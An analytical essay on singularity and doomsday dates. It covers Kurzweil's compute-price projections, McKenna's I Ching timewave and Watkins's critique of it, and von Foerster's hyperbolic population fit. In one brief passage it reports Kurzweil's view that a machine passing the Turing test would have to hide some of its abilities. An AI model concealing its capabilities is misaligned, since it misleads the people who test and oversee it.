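| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Year 1,000 dollars buys 10^26 cps |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Kurzweil's rate in 2005 | 2060 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's rate in 2024 | 2073 |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 2087 |
| 2.07 years | Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine-learning research, 2006 to 2021 | 2100 |
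| 2.5 years | Epoch AI, all GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2117 |

A trend that has lasted twenty years may not last another sixty or ninety, so these years are not forecasts. The starting level is also uncertain, and if it is ten times too high, the date in the second row moves to 2077. But every row gives a date at least fifteen years after 2045. For 2045 to hold under the original definition, computing power per dollar would have to grow much faster than it has since Kurzweil made the forecast.

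His prediction for the early 2030s has held up much better. At sixteen months per doubling, 1,000 dollars would buy 10^17 cps in about 2033. Spending a trillion dollars a year would then add as much computing power as all human brains have, much as he predicted in the main text. By 2045 a year's production would be about 500 times the human total, which might well transform society but is far below the billion times he predicted.

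Higher spending could make up some of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so spending must be growing by a factor of about 1.7. This can't continue for long. At that rate, a trillion dollars would grow in about nine years to more than 100 trillion, close to the value of the world's current annual output. Kurzweil assumed much slower growth, tenfold every twenty-five years. If spending keeps rising at his rate after 2030, the appendix curve reaches the billionfold ratio in 2047 instead of 2049.

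### Why a billion?

AI Impacts mainly criticized Kurzweil's threshold. On his figures, by the early 2030s people would already be adding as much machine computing every year as all human brains contain. He also expects machines to have advantages that brains lack, such as accurate memory and the ability to share skills and run at full capacity. Heดdoes not call this the singularity only because it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. AI Impacts could not see why the events of the mid-2040s would be profoundly disruptive but those of the early 2030s would not. It suggested that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened.

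This is a strong objection, because the choice of threshold greatly changes the date. With spending at a trillion dollars a year, the appendix curve gives 2026 for yearly production of computing power equal to that of all human brains, 2034 for a thousand times as much, 2042 for a million times and 2049 for a billion times. The calculation gives no reason to treat any of these levels as the point where unaided people can no longer follow technical progress, which is how Kurzweil defines the singularity.

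The calculation counts only the hardware made in one year instead of all the hardware in use, a smaller gap that AI Impacts also noticed. Near the end of Kurzweil's curve, production grows about 2.7 times a year, so all earlier years add only about 60 percent to the latest year's output. Counting all the hardware would move the date about six months earlier.

Kurzweil has since changed his description of 2045 but not the date. *The Singularity is Nearer* drops the billionfold figure and predicts that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud and expand their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

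The billion compares one year's production of machines with all of humanity, while the millions compare an enhanced mind with the same mind before enhancement. On the 2005 figures, an equal share of one year's production would give each of ten billion people a billion brains' worth of computing. Expanding every mind a millionfold would take only a thousandth of that production, so the newer description would be easier to fulfil if computing power were the only obstacle. But it also requires a way to connect a brain to that much hardware, and computing prices don't show when surgeons or engineers will manage that. Kurzweil also did not simply replace the billion with the millions, since *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold by merging" with machines.

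His supporters use yet another definition. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, wrote in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026) that Kurzweil expects the singularity by 2045, and described it as the point where AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and starts to improve itself. Kurzweil's 2005 figures put AI surpassing combined human intelligence in the early 2030s, if computing power is the measure. Using 2045 for all these events makes the forecast look more stable than it is.

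### Human-level AI in 2029

Kurzweil set his date for human-level AI before he calculated the 2045 date. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on the 2029 date, with stricter rules than most versions of the test.

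In his 2005 book, Kurzweil supported the 2029 date with separate arguments about hardware and software. He predicted that hardware equal to a brain would cost $1,000 by around 2020, and that the software, which researchers would work out by studying the brain, would take about a decade longer. He reported that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain-scan databases were both doubling about once a year, and that scientists already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He therefore expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, which would leave a few years to build machines that used the same methods.

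However, better scanners do not necessarily bring understanding at the same rate. AI Impacts pointed out that Kurzweil shows software improving "fast" in some sense but never measures its progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made the objection more forcefully in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought such an understanding was unlikely by 2045 because researchers had barely begun to understand the brain and science would have to speed up enormously.

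Allen has been right about the neuroscience so far, since as of 2026 nobody has an effective model of the whole human brain. But AI advanced through neural networks that borrow only loosely from biology. Kurzweil explains in his 2024 book that researchers had the basic idea in the 1960s but largely neglected it until the mid-2010s, when computing became cheap enough for networks with many layers. By his count, the computing power that a dollar buys increased about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. Cheap hardware therefore helped to solve the software problem, but without the brain scans that Kurzweil had relied on in 2005. The success of these systems supports his general confidence in computing power more than it supports his derivation of 2029.

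Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected it around 2060, and notes that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached 2029 by May 2022. He has not moved his own date earlier in response. On Science Friday he said a machine would probably pass the Turing test sooner, but he saw no reason to change his prediction. Of 2045 he said, "I'm sticking with that prediction." In a later interview with Diamandis, which TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarises, he again kept 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. He expected many systems in 2026 to remind people of AGI without convincing them, and thought people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028.

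A machine that passed Kurzweil's version of the Turing test would be well above human level in many ways. Kurzweil observes that it would have to hide some of its abilities, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would give it away. He expects AI to surpass the best humans in most fields by 2029, which comes close to the event that Vinge expected by 2030. The 2045 forecast concerns the sixteen years after 2029, and his argument for that part is weaker.

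### Economics and the choice of trends

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q in *Singularity draft review* (2005), thought that Moore's law was the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously. He asked what would happen to the economy if computing became a thousand times cheaper in twenty years. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to economic growth would fade towards zero and the rest of the economy would carry on as before. Alternatively, digital technology might take over more kinds of work, and each would start to improve at the pace of computing. Quiggin's example was telecommunications, where productivity growth had been 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and then, around 1990, jumped to about 70 percent a year for anything that companies could send digitally.

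Which outcome occurs depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly the amount people buy responds to the price. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more on it, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less, and its share shrinks. Spending stays the same when the elasticity is one. Quiggin judged in 2005 that it was slightly above one, and he would not rule out very rapid growth, but he was still unconvinced that the singularity was near.

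Another reason for his doubt was that in some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so exponentially cheaper computers bring only steady progress. Vinge had half-jokingly suggested a similar relation between software and hardware in 2003. This is a serious difficulty for Kurzweil because he measures intelligence by the amount of computing. If a billion times more computing power brought only thirty equal steps of improvement, one for each doubling, "a billion times more powerful" would describe the machines' hardware better than their abilities.

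Kurzweil answered the economic question in his 2005 questions and answers by saying that everything of importance will eventually become an information technology. He expected inexpensive table-top machines to make almost any physical product from raw materials by the 2020s, which would let manufacturing improve as quickly as computing. No such machines exist, so his schedule is late, at least for manufacturing. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes a similar forecast, that growing wealth would make the debts people worried about at the time look like "a molehill by 2040". The article, written more than halfway from 2005 to 2040, asked whether readers felt that any of this was coming true.

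Demand for AI chips, however, fits the second of Quiggin's outcomes. Each year, buyers get about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar and 2.5 times as much total computing power, so their spending is rising quickly as the price falls. Better AI software also attracts buyers, so these figures don't measure elasticity alone. They also cover only one industry, and Quiggin's argument is about how far its pace spreads to the others. Quiggin (2026) republished the review that October in *The Singularity has been postponed* because he thought it already contained the analysis economists now needed for AI and growth. His subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always "20 years away".

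Kurzweil's choice of evidence has also drawn criticism. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* notes his many graphs of exponential growth, on subjects from memory chips to genetic databases, and objects that he left out the many technologies that did not follow his law. Quiggin gives transport as an example. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. Processor clock speeds, which Kurzweil did graph, stopped rising quickly at about the time the book appeared.

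Kurzweil can reply that he made the claim only for information technologies and had more than forty graphs. He can add that a stalled measure matters little if engineers find another way to increase performance, as they did when clock speeds levelled off. Slow ships and cars don't directly affect his date, which rests on a single trend, the computing power that 1,000 dollars buys, but they do weaken the case for a general law. Without one, the main reason to expect the price of computing to fall ever faster until the 2040s is that it did so during the twentieth century, but since 2005 it has fallen more slowly than the law required.

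## How did McKenna arrive at 21 December 2012?

McKenna counted 24,576 days forward from the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which gave him 18 November 2012. He later moved the date 33 days forward, to 21 December, to match the end of a cycle in the Maya calendar. He derived the length of the count from the I Ching, but his choice of Hiroshima as the starting point had no basis in it. His calculation used no measurements of technology, unlike the forecasts of Vinge and Kurzweil, who began with trends in computer hardware.

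### Novelty theory

McKenna believed that the universe has grown more complex since it began, and that each stage has come faster than the one before. He called this complexity "novelty", and also gave "degree of connectedness" as a synonym. In his 1987 article *Temporal Resonance*, he traced novelty from the hot plasma of the early universe through atoms, stars, molecules and animals to language and writing. His biographer, St John (2023), reports in *Terence McKenna's Psychedelic Compressionism* that by the late 1990s McKenna was claiming that twenty years produced as much novelty as a billion years had five billion years ago.

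In McKenna's theory, the opposite of novelty is habit, the tendency of things to go on as before. Novelty increases over the long run but can decline for centuries. He took the term "novelty" from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who described the world as many things growing together into one. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin also thought evolution was heading for a final state, his "Omega Point", but he put it in the remote future. McKenna expected this final state within his own lifetime and suspected people would have found him more credible if he had put it further off.

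McKenna never found a way to measure novelty. Matthew Watkins (2010), a British mathematician who had studied the theory closely, noted that the idea works well enough intuitively but becomes vague when anyone tries to define or quantify it. McKenna counted wars and plagues as novelty, along with inventions. According to Scientific American, when John Horgan asked him about Nazi Germany in 1999, he replied that it had "served a useful purpose" by forcing the twentieth century to deal with fascism. With a definition this broad, a sympathetic reader can find an event to explain almost any movement of the curve.

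The theory began at La Chorrera in Colombia in 1971, where McKenna and his brother Dennis took large amounts of psilocybin mushrooms. He said that a voice in his head had described a map of all space and time, which led him to the I Ching. He built the first version around his own life, with the wave starting at his mother's recent death and ending on his birthday, 16 November 1971, which passed without incident. According to *Seventies Dreams and 21st Century Realities* (Whitesides and Hoopes, 2012), a history of the beliefs about 2012, he then tried other dates, including the approach of Comet Kohoutek in 1973. By 1975, when the brothers published *The Invisible Landscape*, he had settled on the bombing of Hiroshima as the start of the last long cycle.

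### From 64 hexagrams to a curve

The I Ching contains 64 hexagrams, figures made of six broken or unbroken lines. Their traditional order, the King Wen sequence, arranges them in pairs. The second hexagram in each pair is usually the first turned upside down, but the order of the pairs looks random.

McKenna counted how many lines change from each hexagram to the next. The first hexagram has six unbroken lines and the second has six broken ones, so the first count is 6. The next two counts are 2 and 4. Comparing the last hexagram with the first completes a list of 64 numbers.

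McKenna found that the list contains no fives and has exactly three even numbers for every odd one. When he graphed it and turned a copy upside down, the two graphs also fitted together at the ends. A computer generated more than 27,000 random sequences with the same kind of pairs, and only four had all three properties. He concluded that someone had arranged the hexagrams deliberately. The test is weaker than it looks, because he chose the properties after studying the sequence, and almost any random order has some rare combination of features. Even a deliberate arrangement might have nothing to do with time.

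To make the timewave, McKenna laid the graph against its upside-down copy, so that one ran forward and the other backward. He treated this double graph as a single line of a larger hexagram, and put six of them in a row to get 6 × 64 = 384 positions. Over the row he laid two double graphs three times as large, for the two three-line halves of a hexagram, and one six times as large, for the whole. Watkins, in *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?*, his 1996 critique, condensed the rest of the procedure into a formula. Apart from one disputed step, it amounts to

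v = |s₁ + 3s₂ + 6s₃| + |g₁ + 3g₂ + 6g₃|

where v is the number for a given position, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the differences in slope between the forward and backward graphs at the small, medium and large scales, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the gaps between them. The vertical bars mean that minus signs are dropped from each total. The 384 results begin 0, 0, 0, 2, 7, 4. They start with zeros because the forward and backward graphs fit together at the ends.

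The programmer Peter Meyer, who wrote the timewave software with McKenna, turned these numbers into a continuous curve. As Meyer (1999) explains in *The Mathematical Definition of the Timewave*, the curve adds up copies of the same pattern at different scales:

y(x) = … + v(64x)/64 + v(x) + 64v(x/64) + 64²v(x/64²) + …

Here x is the number of days before the zero date, v(x) is the number at position x in the list, which repeats every 384 days, and y is the height of the timewave. A falling curve means increasing novelty. At x = 0 every term is zero, which gives the curve its built-in end point. The 1975 version used only the larger scales. Meyer added the smaller ones in 1986, which made the curve a true fractal, with the same kind of detail at every magnification.

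If x becomes 64 times as large, so does y. The curve therefore has the same shape 64 times as far from the zero date, and McKenna thought that events in the two periods would resemble each other. He called this resonance. For example, a point about 24 years before December 2012 corresponds to one about 1,540 years before it, so McKenna's graphs paired the American presidential election of November 1988 with the final collapse of the Roman Empire, which he dated to 475.

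### The long cycles

McKenna also used 6 and 64 to calculate a set of cycles, and compared their lengths with periods in astronomy.

| Calculation | Days | Approximate length | McKenna's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 64 | 384 | 1.05 years | 13 lunar months, or 383.9 days |
| 384 × 64 | 24,576 | 67.3 years | Six sunspot cycles of 11.2 years |
| 24,576 × 64 | 1,572,864 | 4,306 years | Two ages of the zodiac |

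The match with the lunar months is close, but the length of the sunspot cycle is only an average, and individual cycles can be several years shorter or longer. McKenna also multiplied 4,306 years by 6 instead of 64 to get about 25,800 years, roughly the time the Earth's axis takes to complete one wobble. Allowing either multiplier made matches easier to find.

Watkins questioned McKenna's use of the current length of an Earth day as the curve's basic unit. McKenna applied the curve to the whole history of the universe, including billions of years before the Earth existed. Even on Earth, days used to be shorter, because the planet's rotation has slowed over time.

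### From Hiroshima to the Maya calendar

McKenna assumed that a very novel event marks the start of each cycle, and that the zero date would come early in the twenty-first century because history was speeding up. He therefore needed an event in the mid-twentieth century. *The Invisible Landscape*, which Meyer quotes in *Terence McKenna's Timewave Zero Theory*, pointed to the end of the Second World War and the use of atomic weapons, and put the end of the cycle "around the year 2012".

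Counting 24,576 days from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 gives 18 November 2012. The first 24,472 days, including leap days, cover the 67 years to 6 August 2012, and the remaining 104 days run to 18 November.

Hiroshima is one reasonable choice among others for the most novel event of that period. Meyer (2014), in *The Zero Date Reconsidered*, looked for candidates between 1935 and 1965 and suggested the assassination of John F. Kennedy on 22 November 1963. Adding 24,576 days to that date gives 6 March 2031. Events across the whole period would give zero dates from 2002 to 2032. This range includes all of Vinge's interval, but the calculation does not involve superhuman intelligence.

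Meyer also found that the curve does not support the first assumption. Whatever the zero date, the curve starts climbing into habit 24,576 days before it. If the zero date is 18 November 2012, the curve therefore starts moving away from novelty at Hiroshima, although McKenna had dated the curve by treating Hiroshima as extremely novel.

The Maya counted long periods in baktuns of 144,000 days. A cycle of 13 baktuns lasts 1,872,000 days, or about 5,125 years. In 1983 the archaeologist Robert Sharer published a table that put the end of the current cycle on 21 December 2012, the winter solstice. According to Whitesides and Hoopes, McKenna changed his date to match, apparently after learning of this result.

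McKenna told the story differently. In *Temporal Resonance*, he wrote that he had chosen 22 December as the best fit with history, and had later learned "to my amazement" that the Maya cycle ended on the same date. He told Horgan much the same in 1999. But Whitesides and Hoopes quote him telling an audience at Ojai, California, in April 1985 that the Maya cycle ended on the winter solstice, 34 days after the date he had reached through the I Ching. The 1985 version is more believable, since McKenna had no reason to invent a mismatch. It also fits the arithmetic if he thought the solstice would fall on 22 December, 34 days after 18 November. He usually gave 22 December until 1990, when 21 December became the software's default, according to Meyer's *History of the Timewave Zero Software* (1999).

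The historical fit could hardly have settled the question anyway, because on a graph of a thousand years a shift of 33 days is about one part in 11,000, too small to see. The shift matters only for recent events, and it did not improve the match with Hiroshima, since it moved the bombing into a stretch where the curve has no major rise or fall.

McKenna seems to have reached the year 2012 before he knew the correct Maya date, so that part of the agreement may be coincidence. Even so, the calendar gave him no independent prediction. Sharer thought that a new cycle would simply begin the next day. The only known ancient Maya inscription that records the date, from Tortuguero in Mexico, does not mention the end of the world. Whitesides and Hoopes report a reading in which it describes a ceremony where people dress and display the figure of a god.

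### Other zero dates from the same curve

Meyer stressed that the timewave does not imply any particular date, just as a ruler's markings show distances from its zero mark but not where to place the ruler.

In 2014, after McKenna's date had failed, Meyer tried other ways of choosing the zero date. He observed that the curve begins a major descent 16,384 days before it. This follows from the list of 384 numbers, which has a small peak of 7 at position 4. Because the pattern repeats at scales of 64, the same peak appears at 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 days. If the peak represents the Arab oil embargo of 17 October 1973, the zero date is 26 August 2018.

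Resonance provides another method. If two similar events occupy matching points on the curve, the earlier one must be 64 times as far from the zero date as the later one. With d₁ and d₂ as the dates of the earlier and later events, expressed as running counts of days, the zero date z satisfies

z − d₁ = 64(z − d₂), so z = (64d₂ − d₁)/63

Meyer tried the assassinations of Julius Caesar in 44 BC and Kennedy in 1963, which are 732,930 days apart. Dividing this interval by 63 gives about 11,634 days, or nearly 32 years. Counting forward from Kennedy's death then gives a zero date of 28 September 1995.

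| Anchor | Rule | Zero date |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | 24,576 days later | 18 November 2012 |
| End of the dollar's link to gold, 1971 | 16,384 days later | 23 June 2016 |
| Arab oil embargo, 1973 | 16,384 days later | 26 August 2018 |
| Assassinations of Caesar and Kennedy | Resonance by a factor of 64 | 28 September 1995 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1,536 days later | 25 November 2005 |
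| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 3,136 days later | 13 April 2010 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 6,144 days later | 8 July 2018 |

The last three rows use the starting points of the three deepest descents in the final twenty years of the curve. Meyer preferred 8 July 2018. He rejected 1995, 2005 and 2010 because those dates had passed without the end of history, not because of anything in the curve.

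One of the other dates, 23 June 2016, was the day of the British referendum on leaving the European Union. Successes like this, which a supporter could call remarkable, are easy to find afterwards. With seven dates to choose from and no definition of the event, at least one date was likely to fall near some important news.

### The Watkins objection

Watkins had hoped that McKenna had discovered something real but explained it badly. Instead, he learned that McKenna had not calculated the 2012 date from the mathematics and that many steps in the construction had no justification. In early 1996 the two men discussed the problems over several days at Palenque, a Maya site in Mexico.

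The most serious problem was a step called the "half twist", which reverses the signs of half the slope values in one part of the calculation. As a result, some of the terms s₁, s₂ and s₃ change sign at fixed points along the row of 384. At position 40, for example, the slope terms are −3, −1 and 1, and the gaps are 2, 3 and 2. Without the half twist, the slope total is −3 − 3 + 6 = 0 and the gap total is 2 + 9 + 12 = 23, so the result is 23. With the half twist, the first −3 becomes 3, so the slope total is 6 and the result is 29. *The Invisible Landscape* did not mention this step. Meyer discovered it in 1994 while reconstructing the calculation, and admitted in a footnote to the software manual that the reason for it was "not well understood at present".

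McKenna said he could not remember why he had included the half twist, then suggested that it preserved a geometric property of the layered graphs. Watkins showed that this could not be right, because the step loses geometric information. Two places where the graphs have the same slopes and gaps can receive different numbers only because they lie at different positions in the row.

Watkins thought it most likely that someone had adjusted the numbers to make the curve fit history better. He had no direct evidence for this, and Meyer did not know whether McKenna or one of the programmers who helped him in the 1970s had added the half twist. But the objection applies whatever the motive was, because if the half twist is unjustified, there is no reason to prefer the resulting curve to the one without it.

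According to Watkins, McKenna admitted by the end of their discussions that the theory appeared to have "no basis in rational thought". McKenna then posted an account of the objection that Watkins considered misleading, took it down after Watkins complained, and published Watkins's own account on his website. In his written reply, *Watkins Answered*, McKenna took the objection to be that his method did not preserve the qualities he had meant it to measure, and he went back through the steps that turned the graph into numbers.

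McKenna kept the theory. The physicist John Sheliak produced a revised set of 384 numbers, and McKenna presented the new wave as an improvement. At least four versions of the number set now exist, which Meyer calls Kelley, Watkins, Sheliak and Huang Ti in *The Four Number Sets*. The Kelley set is the original, and the Watkins set comes from the same calculation without the half twist. Meyer says these two sets produce only slightly different curves.

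McKenna's claims about the historical fit are hard to reconcile. In 1996 he agreed with Watkins that the curve without the half twist did not seem to map novelty as the original had. Yet he later claimed that removing the half twist had produced an even better timewave. If he could see a convincing match with history in both versions, the match is poor evidence for either.

When Watkins challenged him about this change of mind, McKenna replied that the theory was worth spreading even if it had no basis in truth, because if enough people expected a global transformation in 2012, they might act in ways that made one more likely. Watkins found this irresponsible but later conceded that McKenna might have had a point.

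### How the date became linked with machine intelligence

McKenna's interest in technology set him apart from most other writers on 2012. R. U. Sirius, who writes about technology and the counterculture, compared him with Kurzweil shortly before the date. Sirius (2012) writes in *An Insufficiently Advanced Technology For McKenna's Magical 2012* that McKenna expected a world in which whatever people imagined would simply come to be. McKenna connected this with virtual reality, machines that build objects atom by atom and devices that people control with their minds. But he also thought that technology would be ugly and lethal without spiritual values to guide it.

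By 1999 artificial intelligence had become one of McKenna's main candidates for the event. In the New York lecture that Horgan attended, he named it alongside the internet, nanotechnology and genetic engineering as a force that was breaking up old ways of thinking. He expected superhuman machines soon, and said that people would be in serious trouble if those machines lacked compassion. The next day he told Horgan that nobody knows what a mind is when it runs at "multi-gigahertz speeds", an idea that resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity. Horgan answered that AI was a joke with a record of failed predictions. That judgement now looks wrong, but the progress of AI since then doesn't support McKenna's date.

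Writers list McKenna beside Vinge and Kurzweil because all three described accelerating change that would lead, within a few decades, to a future that people could not understand in advance. In 1987, six years before Vinge's essay, McKenna even used the word "singularity" for the end of his process. But he had reached the year 2012 by 1975 and the exact day by about 1990, and neither choice depended on AI or the speed of computers.

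### After the date passed

By February 2012 there were more than 2,000 books about the supposed importance of the year, according to Whitesides and Hoopes. Sirius wrote in January that McKenna had never taken his role as a prophet as seriously as some of his followers did. Sirius felt certain that McKenna, had he lived, would have been more surprised if a magical transformation had happened on the day than disappointed if it hadn't. St John later suggested that the timewave may have been an elaborate joke, though he also saw it as an expression of grief for McKenna's mother.

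None of the events McKenna had mentioned took place on 21 December 2012, and some people said this proved the theory worthless. Meyer objected that McKenna had only estimated the date, so its failure did not refute the curve, and he built 8 July 2018 into the timewave calculator on his website. His defence is logically correct, but it gives up the prediction that had made the timewave famous. It would not help Vinge or Kurzweil in the same way, because their dates come from claims about hardware that people can check separately.

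After July 2018 also passed, Meyer accepted that no evidence supported any particular zero date, and that without one the theory could not explain or predict anything.

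## What dates come from curves that run to infinity?

Some forecasters fit historical data with a formula that becomes infinite at a finite date, and take that date as their forecast. Such fits have given 2026 for world population, about 2052 for population and stock prices together, the late 2020s for lists of historical milestones, and about 2047 for world output. These forecasters did not have to pick an event to anchor their curve, as McKenna did, or a threshold, as Kurzweil did. The 2026 date has now passed. The formula behind it matched real population well for about thirty years after its publication.

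### Why the formula becomes infinite

If a population N grows at a rate proportional to its square, then dN/dt = N²/k, where k is a constant. A population twice as large adds four times as many people a year, so its percentage growth rate is twice as high and its next doubling takes half as long. The solution is the hyperbola N = k/(T − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches T. If k is 180 billion, the population is 3 billion sixty years before T, 6 billion thirty years before and 12 billion fifteen years before.

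The reciprocal, 1/N, falls by the same amount every year, so its graph is a straight line that reaches zero in year T. The growth equation doesn't contain T, which depends on the starting population. A forecaster has to find T by extending the line.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) summarizes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that gives a plausible reason why human population might follow this rule. In the model, more people have more ideas, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to population. For most of history, better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes, so population grew in step with knowledge. Doubling the population therefore doubled its growth rate, as the square law requires.

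### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known date of this kind comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot at the University of Illinois. They began with the usual assumption that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, but argued that people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature, and growth per person might then rise with population.

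They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is nearly the square law. It typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent, and the stated error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The date was given to two decimal places of a year, which narrows it only to about four days in mid-November. Friday the 13th is one of them and was also von Foerster's birthday, so the exact day was probably a joke.

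The paper argued that the forecast was fairly safe because it extended nearly 2,000 years of data by only 4 percent, from 1958 to 2026. Measured in doublings, the extension is much larger. On the fitted curve, population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958. It then had to double three more times by 2020, and infinitely many times in the seven years after that. The paper also extended the formula backwards for fun and found a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The formula clearly failed that far in the past, but the fit gave no indication of when it would fail in the future.

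The fit also depends on the population estimates used. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 0, while Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of 300 million.

### When the fit broke

The table compares the formula's population figures with the real ones. The last column applies the same method to recent growth alone, by drawing a straight line through 1/N for each row and the row above it and extending the line to zero.

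| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Date implied by growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.8 | 1.0 | |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2050 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2039 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2059 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 2092 |

In 1960, extrapolating the previous three decades of population growth gave the same year for infinite population as the paper's 2,000 years of data. By 1974, population was higher than the paper had projected. After that, the implied date receded faster than the calendar advanced, moving 33 years later between 2000 and 2020.

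The population growth rate stopped rising soon after the paper came out. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, it peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, though Johansen and Sornette put the peak at 2.1 percent in 1970. The formula predicted growth of only about 1.5 percent in the early 1960s, so by 1974 the actual population was about 14 percent higher than predicted. Between 1974 and 1987, population grew by about 1.7 percent a year while the formula predicted 2.1, and the gap shrank to 7 percent. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says population fell below the prediction around 1993.

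This sequence makes it hard to test a singularity date by checking the curve along the way. In 1987 the formula was off by about 7 percent, as small an error as in the original fit, but the acceleration on which the date depended had ended more than fifteen years before. The demographer Harold Dorn was right to distrust the forecast in 1962, but he also thought it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). It took decades for the population figures to show that the forecast was unreliable.

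The cause was a change in how families behaved. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that population had grown because sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease meant fewer children died. Death rates can only fall so far, and parents tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Contraception, education for women and the move to cities lowered birth rates further. In the same article, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Von Foerster and his colleagues had treated the speed-up as a permanent effect of a larger population, but much of it came from a one-time fall in child deaths.

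The paper's forecast can be read as conditional, because its subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". The authors wanted governments to prevent this with a "peoplo-stat", a control on fertility that would cut the birth rate by about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so on this reading the world avoided doomsday because the birth rate fell by about as much as the authors proposed. But the paper also claimed that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is more than a conditional warning.

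It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant the article. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern describes him as a trained magician who never admitted to a joke in print. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to revise his reply in a hurry.

When the day came, researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where superintelligent computers were on the agenda, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reported the demographer Peter McDonald's remark that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse argued that the way someone builds a model limits the results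 it can give, and that von Foerster had deliberately chosen an equation that would produce a doomsday. He is right about the equation, because once it assumes that growth per person rises with population, the data can only determine when it reaches infinity.

Von Foerster's curve described human population, but it is also relevant to machine intelligence. Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: the year the singularity was cancelled*, argued that population growth and technology had each driven the other until population growth slowed and the loop broke. AI might restart it by turning money directly into researchers. If so, the square law could apply again, but with a different date, because T depends on where the new growth starts and how strong the feedback is.

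### Later fits to population and output

Johansen and Sornette, two physicists, repeated the exercise with population figures up to 1998 and added estimates of world output and several stock market indices, including the Dow Jones back to 1790. They used a more flexible formula, A + B(T − t)^z, with a starting level A and any exponent z. Curves with T fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all captured the recent acceleration of population, so the formula did not settle the date. When they fitted T as well, they got 2078 for population and about 2068 for the Dow.

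To narrow the range of dates, Johansen and Sornette added waves to the curve that become shorter as it nears the date when it reaches infinity. Each wave lasts a little over a third as long as the one before. Physicists had found such waves in the build-up to material failure, and Johansen and Sornette had reported them before stock market crashes. The new formula fitted the population data about four times more closely, and its best solution gave 2056 and a second gave 2079. They then removed data points from either end and refitted the curve. Seven of the eight versions, all except the one that stopped in 1970, agreed well enough for them to give 2052, plus or minus ten years.

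The better fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a formula with more adjustable constants nearly always fits better and there were few population figures to fit. Johansen and Sornette acknowledged that the figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model, so waves in them may partly reflect how historians filled the gaps. The Dow Jones date of 2053 offers only limited independent support. Johansen and Sornette discarded most of their fits to the Dow because the constants fell outside the ranges they considered acceptable, largely on the basis of earlier crashes. Their preferred curve put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020, but the index did not close above 40,000 until May 2024.

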